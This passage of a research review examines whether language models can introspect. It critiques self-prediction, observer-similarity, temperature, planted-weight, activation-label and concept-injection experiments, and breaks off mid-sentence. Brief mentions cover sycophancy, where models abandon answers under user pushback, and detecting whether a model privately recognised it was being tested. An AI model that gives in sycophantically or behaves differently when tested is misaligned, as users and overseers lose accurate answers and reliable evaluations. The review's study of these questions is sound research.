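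*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. The paper's remedy is to let a model query itself through its API, the interface programs use to send it prompts. The title calls this self-simulation, but in this report's terms it is a rerun, because the model gets an actual response to the altered prompt.

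The sycophancy result is also mild evidence against Llama being able to report its own confidence. A model seems more likely to abandon an answer it was unsure of, so a model with usable access to its confidence should have had an advantage here. However, Llama may back down for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as training that rewarded it for deferring to users. GPT-4o's estimate of a question's difficulty may also be about as useful as Llama's own uncertainty. In the calibration test, Llama's predictions about which multiple-choice option it would pick barely improved with self-prediction training (from 14.0 to 12.9), so it may have had little usable information about its uncertainty on such questions.

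## Controls that change the observer

Binder and colleagues always used a cross-predictor that was clearly a different model from the target. If M1's advantage comes from having the weights that produce its responses, the advantage should shrink as the observer becomes more like M1. Several teams have compared observers that resemble the target to different degrees, though mostly on tasks other than predicting a property of a response.

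### Models that already agree

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The same three researchers, with Harvey Lederman, later proposed the definition of introspection based on how much computation it takes. Some of the models were closely related. For instance, a few versions of OLMo, which the team calls seed variants, differed only in their random initial weights.

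They measured each model's linguistic preferences in two ways. Take a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive value means the model is more likely to write the first sentence. For the other measure, ΔMeta, the team asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They averaged over both orders of the sentences, so that a bias toward answering "1" would cancel out, and repeated this with eight prompts. A second experiment applied the same two measures to pairs of possible next words in a passage.

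If a model bases its answers on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should correlate with its ΔDirect. But they could also correlate because both reflect knowledge of English that all the models share. Song and colleagues therefore correlated model A's answers with model B's probabilities for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They looked for a same-model effect, in which A's answers fit A's own probabilities better than expected from the similarity between models. They measured similarity by family relationship and by the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values.

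They found no such effect. The grammar analysis excluded sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, leaving 294. A's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of a seed variant or another member of its family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. The word-prediction experiment also found no effect, including on nonsense sentences and strings of random words, which have no correct answer to push the models towards agreement. There was no effect among the largest models alone either.

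The regression in this analysis that adjusts for similarity in ΔDirect is less informative than it looks, because even a model that reported its own preferences perfectly would fail the test. Suppose ΔMeta and ΔDirect were identical for A. Its answers would then correlate with B's probabilities exactly as strongly as its own probabilities do. If that similarity were 0.6, the correlation would also be 0.6, and for A paired with itself both numbers would be 1. Every pair would lie on one straight line, so the regression would find no same-model effect.

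The slope of the line is better evidence. It would be 1 for perfect self-reporters, and it was 0.10 in the grammar experiment. The models seem to have answered mostly from their shared knowledge of English and relied little on their own probabilities. This counts against both self-simulation and any deeper access on these questions.

Song and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with that of Binder and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in more than the choice of observer. Song and colleagues did no finetuning, and in the earlier experiment the models that weren't finetuned were also poor at predicting themselves. Naphade and colleagues also compared models without finetuning, but asked them about their own responses. Song and colleagues asked about English, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and a model that answers from a knowledge of grammar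 is doing what it was asked. Song and colleagues suggest that finetuning, and the lack of a control for similarity, might explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage. They add that a different setting, perhaps with larger commercial models, could still produce a positive result.

Blandfort and Pawar found nearly the same pattern for rates of behaviour such as giving in to pushback. The correlation between each model's predictions about itself and its own behaviour was only 0.02 higher than the correlation between those predictions and other models' behaviour. They also gave a model its own measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, correlated at 0.28.

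They also estimated how much of a model's behavior was specific to that model. On a test of capability, models did poorly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. On tests of whether agents follow policies, the share reached about 97%. This share is worth measuring before comparing observers, because if M1 behaves like the other models, it can have perfect access to itself and still show no advantage.

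### Explainers that start from the target's weights

The finetuning experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* are closer to the original design and include observers nearly identical to the target. In the largest set of comparisons, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The team trained it and several other models to describe what the target's internal features represent.

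A feature here is a direction in the target's activations that becomes active on a certain kind of input, such as the names of cities. The team took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many such directions. They inserted a feature into the explainer's input in place of an ordinary word and trained the explainer to describe what the feature encodes. A separate model then rated how closely each description of a feature left out of training matched a reference description. The team also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were absent from training, and scored how well each description predicted where the target would show that activation.

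| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity of activations to the target's | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation layer trained first | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation layer | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
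| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target model explained itself better than either Qwen3-8B or a Llama model almost nine times the target's size could explain it. The team concludes that models have privileged access to their own internals, which they define as explaining themselves more accurately than other models can after training.

Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, has the same architecture and very similar training, and it did about as well as the target. The target's instruction-trained version was also just as good on features and only about three points worse on whole activations. When the team repeated the feature test with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, Gemma's instruction-trained version explained the target's features better than the target did, scoring 57.1 to the target's 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

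This fits the explanation for such results in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, that an explainer does well when it already shares the target's representations, as Llama-3-8B mostly does. The two results for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so it needs a layer that translates one into the other. When the team trained that layer beforehand to match the two models' activations, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, so a better translation recovered part of what the target got from its own weights.

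The task also requires less self-access than the word "introspection" suggests. The experimenter puts the feature into the explainer's input as a vector, so the explainer only has to interpret that vector and doesn't have to detect anything about its own processing.

The team acknowledges that they finetune the explainer but keep the target fixed, so even an explainer that started as the target is only a near-copy of it after training. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by measuring M1's behaviour after its finetuning and training M2 on that behaviour. The feature experiments compare several explainers that started at different distances from a fixed target, and those that started closest did best.

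Shared representations also made learning faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was also lower. M1 may have had a similar advantage in learning from the records of its own behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In two further tasks, the team asked what the target would output after an experimenter changed something. For both, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to explain itself and the other.

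The first task used activation patching, such as copying activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, what it would become. In the second task, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would have answered without the hint.

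| Task | Target | Exact match, target explains itself | Exact match, other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model was its own best explainer on both tasks, so a difference in general ability can't account for the result. The 25-point gap for Qwen on hints is larger than any gap that Binder and colleagues reported between a self-predictor and a cross-predictor.

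Self-simulation most easily explains the hint task, because an explainer with nearly Qwen's weights can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question. The patching task may allow something similar. When explainers were trained without seeing the inserted activation, their exact matches fell only to 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama. Both still did better than the other model, which did see the activation. Much of their accuracy must therefore have come from the text of the question and what they had learned in training.

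Neither of these two tasks tested a closely related model as the explainer. If Llama-3-8B could explain Llama-3.1-8B's patching results as well as Llama-3.1-8B can, similar models would again share the advantage. If it did clearly worse, the exact weights would matter more here than they do for describing features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets the success of explainers that start from the target as a sign that the target already encodes much of what they need. It concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

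### No advantage on more varied questions

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a wider range of questions and found no advantage for the self-predictor. They used Qwen3-8B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly the same pair as in the hint experiment. The predictor was given a conversation and predicted, yes or no, whether an edit to the prompt, such as renaming the parameters as mentioned earlier, would change the target's behaviour.

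The team found the correct answers by running the edited prompts many times. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved it by at most 15. For each target, they trained the target and the other model on the same 23,944 examples, then tested both on about 1,400 or 1,500 new ones. Neither target predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had not been trained on either target's behaviour.

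Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from the hint experiment. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage for hints with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. They also suggest that varied questions may require more training, because both predictors would have to learn how the target generally behaves before the self-predictor could learn to use anything only it has.

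Another possible explanation is that self-simulation is limited. In the hint experiment, the missing piece is one letter. In the example with renamed parameters, the behaviour is a mistake about a single function in an explanation of a 50-line animation script. As with predicting whether it will back down, a model probably can't simulate this in one forward pass, so it can only use patterns that another model can learn equally well.

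The team also checked whether training had moved the self-predictor too far from the target. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changing its behaviour in ordinary conversation. Its difference from the original was about as small as the one caused by storing the weights at lower precision, but it predicted the original's behaviour no better than before. The changes from training therefore probably weren't hiding an advantage at self-prediction, at least for this model.

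### A small advantage for self-written explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points the other way, with its finding that a model's own explanations help outside predictors more than other models' explanations do. The test involved no finetuning. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the predictor had to guess its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol. The team scores an explanation by how much it improves the guess, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

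Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The outside explanations came from models that had given the same original answer. In all five families tested, the model's own explanation produced a higher normalized gain than the outside explanations. The difference ranged from 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 (GPT-5), and none of the confidence intervals included zero.

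These differences are consistent but small. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, a 3-point difference in normalized gain is a 0.9-point difference in accuracy (0.03 × 30).

The outside explainers also had only one patient and one answer in common with the target, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' cross-predictors had almost 24,000 examples of the target's behaviour. Two models can agree about a 55-year-old patient for different reasons. If age strongly influences GPT-5's answer, its explanation is more likely to mention age, because the same weights produced both. An outsider given GPT-5's judgements of thousands of other patients might also have mentioned age.

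The order of the output may also have contributed. The team randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that came first could influence the answer, so it would naturally contain information about how the model decides. An explanation from a model in another family had no such influence on that answer.

The two results are therefore compatible. A model's own account can contain more information about its decisions than an account from a model in another family, while thousands of records can make another model equally good at predicting the effects of edits. Neither experiment included an observer that closely resembled the target. The comparison of explanations deliberately excluded models from the same family, the models most likely to remove the advantage.

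### Near-copies and siblings

An experiment designed around this problem would repeat the original self-prediction task with observers that differ from M1 in a controlled way.

One control would use a near-copy of M1 as the observer, such as a seed variant that gives almost the same responses. The experimenter would train it on the same records of M1's behaviour as any other cross-predictor. If M1 self-simulates, the near-copy should predict M1 almost as well by simulating itself, because their responses usually match. Suppose the two agree on 95% of prompts and M1 predicts itself with 48.5% accuracy. Under the assumptions of the earlier two-step calculation, the near-copy would reach about 46.7%. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference of less than two points would be hard to detect.

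Testing the near-copy would show how much of the original 13 to 17 point advantage depends on M1 in particular. If the advantage disappeared, we could not tell why, because a near-copy shares M1's responses and, in most cases, the distinctions that make M1's behaviour easy to learn.

A modified copy of M1 could separate self-simulation from an advantage that comes from M1's internal representations. The experimenter would finetune the copy on another model's direct responses, so that it continues "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Chad" instead of "Togo". A short finetuning run should leave most of the copy's internal representations unchanged. The experimenter would then train both models on the same records of M1's behaviour and test them on new prompts where their direct responses differ.

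If M1's advantage is only a head start in learning from the records, the sibling should have nearly the same head start and predict M1 nearly as well. If M1 simulates its response, the sibling should do worse, and its errors should tend to match its own response. For example, when asked for the second character of M1's response, the sibling should often answer "h", from its own response "Chad", where M1 answers "o".

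| Observer | M1's advantage if it only learns faster from the records | M1's advantage if it self-simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | Large | Large |
| Near-copy | Small | Small |
| Sibling with different responses | Probably small | Large |
| Observer that can run M1 | None | None |

The sibling is the only observer in the table for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. However, training it to predict M1 could spoil the test. The sibling is only a short finetuning run away from M1, so training on thousands of records of M1's behaviour might change its answer from "Chad" back to "Togo". The penalty that Karvonen and colleagues used to hold a model's ordinary behaviour fixed might prevent this, and the experimenter could check by prompting the sibling directly again after training. Training both models to predict the sibling would also help. If each model predicted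 itself better than the other did, the finetuning could not simply have made the sibling a worse learner.

Binder and colleagues came close to this design when they finetuned GPT-4o on Claude's responses. The resulting sibling predicted itself, but they did not train it to predict the original model, or the original to predict it. No later published study appears to have done so.

### An observer that can run the target

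The last row of the table is different from the others, because its outcome is known before anyone runs the experiment. As noted earlier, an observer who may run M1 at temperature 0 can read the property straight off the response. If numerical noise changes the property in a fraction ε of cases, the observer's accuracy is 1 − ε. M1's accuracy at predicting itself can't exceed 1, so

M1's advantage over this observer ≤ 1 − (1 − ε) = ε

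With noise in 2% of cases, M1 could lead by two points at most, and only if it somehow predicted the noise.

The bound holds however M1 arrives at its answers. M1 could have detailed information about which neurons produced "Togo" and how close it came to outputting "Mali", but this would not make the answer "o" more correct. If a question depends only on the output, the output is enough to determine the answer, and further access can't improve it.

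Random sampling limits how accurately anyone can predict a model's responses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates this limit for two of its models by running them repeatedly to find their most likely responses. A predictor that always knew the most likely response would achieve a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictors given the models' own explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. The limit is below 100% because the responses are partly random, and the model couldn't have predicted that randomness either. Anyone who can run the model enough times could close the much larger gap between the limit and the gain achieved with explanations.

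Karvonen and colleagues say that predicting the effect of an edit is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the target can make the edit and observe the result. When they evaluate interpretability tools, they don't allow the tools to change the prompt or the activations, because a tool that could do so would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They defend the task as practice for cases where nobody can check the answer by experiment, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested.

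Running a model may be slow, expensive or dangerous, for instance when the behaviour in question is a long series of actions on a real computer system. This is a good reason to care about M1's advantage over weaker observers, and one could argue that it makes an observer who can run the target too powerful to be a fair comparison. But the advantage is then a practical one, and M1 is still only predicting the output.

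Making the observer weaker or more similar to the model doesn't rule out self-simulation either. Song and colleagues argue that the more the observer, B, resembles the model, A, the more confident we can be that A's better predictions of itself reflect privileged access. But a more similar B also leaves A less room to do better, and an identical B leaves none. If A did beat a very close copy, the likeliest explanation would be that the small difference in weights sometimes changes the response, and self-simulation would produce the same result.

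Questions about internal features are a partial exception to the ceiling. An observer who can only read the target's responses may be unable to work out what a direction in its activations encodes, but one who also has the weights can run the procedure that produced the reference descriptions. The target's advantage over Qwen3-8B on that task measures how much training data and computation the target's weights save.

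Changing the observer can measure how much having M1's weights, or similar ones, helps in predicting M1. But it can't show that M1 has access to anything beyond its output if that output determines the correct answer. To test for such access, experimenters have to ask M1 about something that could differ while its output stays the same.

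## Controls that change the question

A model can produce the same sentence at a low or high temperature, so it can't determine its temperature by working out what it would say. Researchers have asked language models questions of this kind about temperature, the conclusion they would reach after reasoning, the weight they give to different considerations, the state of their activations, and changes an experimenter has made to those activations. Simulating one answer helps much less with these questions than with the country example, but most of them leave some other ordinary explanation open.

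### Sampling temperature

A model's weights do not contain its temperature setting. For each possible next token i, the network computes a score z<sub>i</sub>. The software that runs the network then uses the temperature T to turn the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

If one word has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and the only alternative has 10%, the same scores give 75% and 25% at T = 2, and about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5. The scores don't depend on T, so the only evidence of the temperature is in the words that the software picks.

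Comşa and Shanahan, who proposed the "lightweight" definition of introspection, asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan treated a correct answer as introspection. Song and colleagues suspected that the models were only judging how creative the sentence sounded. They asked two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). For each topic, one prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, one for a "crazy" sentence and one just for a sentence. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 responses per model.

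All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had every model guess the temperature used for each one. Each model saw the sentence and a description of the prompt. If the generating model had any private information about its temperature, it should have guessed more accurately than the other models. It didn't, and neither it nor the other models did better than chance.

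The study shows that a report can look introspective when the model has only judged its own prose. It is less informative about access to activations, because the temperature affects them only through the chosen words. A model might have used one internal trace, the probabilities it gave to those words. At a high temperature, the software often picks words with a low probability. The model computed these probabilities itself, whereas another model can only estimate them, so a model that kept track of them should have had an advantage.

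None of the four models seems to have done this, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. Each wrote its sentence and its verdict in one response, at a temperature of up to 2, while the other guesses came from models running at temperature 0.

### The outcome of later reasoning

When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would conclude about ethical dilemmas after reasoning, its predictions were closer to those conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues used the immediate answer as a baseline because it should be the best prediction available to a model that can simulate an answer only in a single forward pass.

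They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives the two actions after reasoning, and q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> are the ones it gives without reasoning, then

KL = p<sub>A</sub> ln(p<sub>A</sub> / q<sub>A</sub>) + p<sub>B</sub> ln(p<sub>B</sub> / q<sub>B</sub>)

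Suppose the model gives action A a probability of 80% after reasoning. An immediate answer of 50% would have a divergence of 0.19, and a self-prediction of 70% would have a divergence of 0.03. Naphade and colleagues show GPT-5.2's actual averages only in a chart, and describe the divergence as much lower for the self-predictions. They call the results particularly striking "in certain large models", so GPT-5.2 is probably one of their better cases.

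However, the two prompts differ in more than the question. For the immediate answer, the model reads the dilemma and a short request for the probability that it would take each action. For the self-prediction, it also reads that it will work through the dilemma step by step, and that it should predict what its future self will conclude and focus on its own biases and tendencies as an AI model. This extra text could improve the score even if the model had no self-knowledge.

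Asking the model to predict its reasoned answer might simply make it hedge. The reasoned probabilities are averages over ten attempts, so they will often be moderate, and KL divergence penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the reasoned average is 65% for action A and the immediate answer is 95%, the divergence is 0.43. A model that always said 50% would score 0.05, which is much better, without using any information about itself or the dilemma. Comparing the self-predictions with a constant guess of 50% would show how much of the gain comes from hedging.

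The extra text might also make the model judge the dilemma more carefully, as Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of the mechanism suggests. In Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, they found that the answers to the two prompts diverged at layer 60, where attention from the last token was spread more widely over the text in the self-prediction run. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the answers. They call the effect attention diffusion and conjecture that it leads the model to analyze the dilemma more broadly, as written reasoning would.

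If they are right, the self-prediction prompt helps the model think better about the dilemma, which is different from giving it information about its future reasoning. Some of the wider spread may also come from the prompt's length, since attention is divided among more tokens. A good control would change only whose conclusion the model predicts. If GPT-5.2 came just as close to its reasoned answers when asked how a careful adviser would conclude, the gain would have little to do with GPT-5.2 in particular.

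Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). But this result combines the dilemmas with three other tasks: predicting a word of the response, recognising which of several similar questions produced a given response, and guessing a secret word from clues. In the last task, a model could do well with its own clues merely because it makes the same associations when it guesses as when it wrote the clues. The combined result therefore can't show that models have special knowledge of their later reasoning.

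The other models also had less information about the target than M2 did in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, because Naphade and colleagues did not train them on the target's behaviour. Their paper is also unclear about which models' scores were averaged for the comparison. The text describes an average over all the other models, but a caption describes an average over only the best-scoring ones, which would be harder to beat.

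### Planted decision weights

A model can learn what it would choose by simulating itself, but this doesn't directly show why it would choose it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) start from this limitation of the self-prediction experiment. They trained models to make decisions according to hidden preferences and then asked the models to describe those preferences.

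They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chooses between condos, which differ in five attributes such as square footage and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the team drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The better option is the one with the higher score:

score = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>a<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>a<sub>4</sub> + w<sub>5</sub>a<sub>5</sub>

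Here a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>5</sub> are the option's attributes on a common scale, and w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>5</sub> are the weights. The team finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples showed only which option was chosen, not the weights.

The team gave the models 50 new choices per decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they had learned. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models then considered further decisions and reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

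| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any finetuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on weights that nobody planted, before the further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports on weights that nobody planted, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

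Plunkett and colleagues know of no correlation higher than about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights. The near-zero figures in the first row show that common sense could not have produced the reports on planted weights, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

A model can't produce these reports by simulating a single choice. Choosing the larger condo with the lower ceiling could reflect a strong liking for space, a strong dislike of high ceilings, or many other combinations of weights. The team needed dozens of choices to estimate five weights. A model could hardly simulate that many and run a regression on them without writing anything down.

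The model may only need to evaluate one attribute at a time. When asked about ceiling height, it could judge how good or bad a high ceiling would be for Macbeth and turn the strength of that judgement into a number. This would use the same learned associations that drive its choices. The report would then be accurate for much the same reason as an accurate self-prediction, except that the model would evaluate an attribute instead of simulating a response.

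The model may instead be using stored knowledge. From 50 examples of Macbeth's choices, it may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, much as it learned other facts about him from the play. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect, without looking inward. The reports may not even count as introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition, because anyone with the 50 choices could estimate the weights from them.

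Imperfect knowledge of the intended weights would be enough to explain the correlations between GPT-4o's reports and its learned weights. A list of the intended weights would correlate with the learned weights at 0.84, which is higher than the correlation for GPT-4o's own reports, even after the further training. A better test would take cases where the learned and intended weights differ and measure which of the two the reports are closer to.

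The results on weights that nobody planted avoid this problem, but common sense could again explain them. When GPT-4o chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, it presumably relies on general beliefs about what such a person would want, and another model could describe those beliefs about as well. The team did not have another model try. The further training may also have taught the models how to express a preference on a scale from −100 to 100.

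*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report, but points out that the weights are private only from someone limited to one conversation. The response to a single prompt doesn't reveal them, but an outsider can estimate them by giving the model enough choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

### Labels computed from activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models directly about their activations. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

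The team ran a model on short first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer and measured how far the average pointed in a chosen direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if this value was high and 0 if it was low. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one.

One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the independent directions along which the activations vary most. The more labelled examples Llama-3.1-8B saw, the better it predicted new labels. It predicted labels best for the moral direction, and among the principal components, it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report some of their activations.

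A model couldn't get these labels by simulating a response, because no response contains them. But the sentence determines the activations, so a model might be able to predict the label from the words alone. If "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and similar sentences get the label 0, the model only has to learn that sentences about bad deeds get 0.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this with an input-only baseline, a predictor that sees the text but none of the model's internal processing. The baseline used simple linear classifiers that received only the fixed vectors representing the words before the first layer processes them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy on the first principal component, and the paper reports similar results for other components.

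For the moral direction, the team shuffled the labels "moral" and "immoral" randomly among the sentences before fitting the direction. The resulting direction no longer corresponds to anything a reader would notice in the text, but it is still a direction in the model's activations, so a model that could read its activations might learn to report it. Accuracy fell close to the baseline of always guessing the more common label. The same happened with Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model.

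The baseline shows that the task can be done without access to activations, but not that the models did it that way. Ji-An and colleagues had also found that models can report only some directions, so they could reply to the shuffling test that a random direction may not be one of them. This reply would preserve the claim, but it would also mean that the directions models can report are largely the ones whose labels are easy to guess from the text.

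A related study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), used labels for conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt asserts. A model may know that Paris is the capital of France and read that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer showed up in the activations, sorted the strengths into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from labelled examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* compared the model's accuracy with that of classifiers that saw only the unprocessed vectors for two names:

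| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, asserted answer | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, asserted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier that sees "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models, although their input didn't indicate that the prompt contained a conflict. Perhaps they relied on how common the names are, since models' answers about well-known facts tend to be harder to change. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. Still, the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance.

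In another experiment, the researchers added a vector for the asserted answer to the model's activations, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly. They consider this preliminary evidence that the reports depend on the internal state. But a model that estimated the level from the name "Rome" would also change its estimate if someone strengthened its representation of Rome. The experiment shows that the representation affects the report, as would any representation the model uses for the task.

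#### When the text stays the same

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to change their activations, for instance by imitating the sentences labeled 1. The models partly succeeded, but a model that writes a kind sentence will have "kind" activations even if it controls only its words. The effect was much smaller when the sentence came from a dataset rather than the model.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed the choice of words. They had a model repeat one neutral sentence for 50 turns, scored it after each turn, and told it to make the score as high as possible. The score came from a classifier that used the model's activations to judge how positive the sentence was, but the model wasn't told this. In other sessions they reversed the scores or drew them at random. A model that could control the relevant activations would have made them more positive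 under normal scoring and less positive under reversed scoring.

With sentences from film reviews, the measured positivity rose under all three kinds of scoring. Across four models and three datasets, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found small but significant effects in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed. It attributed the effects in freely written text at least partly to pattern matching.

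A model that can't control a state may still be able to report it, so these results don't directly refute the claim about reporting. But they suggest that cues in the text also explain much of the result in the original control experiment.

### Injected concepts

An experimenter can avoid cues in the text by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this in the concept-planting experiments mentioned earlier.

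To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations on requests to talk about other things. He then told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the final question to the end of the response. On control trials, he added nothing.

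He counted a trial as successful only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the concept from its own words. In one unsuccessful trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

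Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 control trials, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3%, and guessing can't explain the successes.

Simulating its usual response would not have helped the model, because the prompt and weights are the same on both kinds of trial and it usually responds that it detects nothing. Records of its past behaviour would not have helped either, because the change exists only in the current run.

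Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations:

- Injection might make a model say "yes" to anything. He injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and it did not say "yes" more often.
- The injection might give the model an urge to talk about the concept, and reporting a thought might be the easiest way to do so. He changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials.
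- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors had to be much larger than the concept vectors before the model noticed anything, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

These checks make the result better evidence of access beyond the output than anything in the self-prediction experiments. But several things could cause a model to report that it detects an injected thought.

#### Injection or just something unusual

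Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates the two claims with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". These trials leave the activations alone and add sentences to the prompt that push the model toward a concept, for instance by telling it that it is obsessed with apples.

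The researchers could not alter the activations of Claude models, so they used open-weight models. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", it answered "injection" on 10.9% of real injection trials, none of the control trials, and 48.5% of trials with a pushing prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also labelled pushing prompts as injections.

The team then allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. For one wording of the task, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

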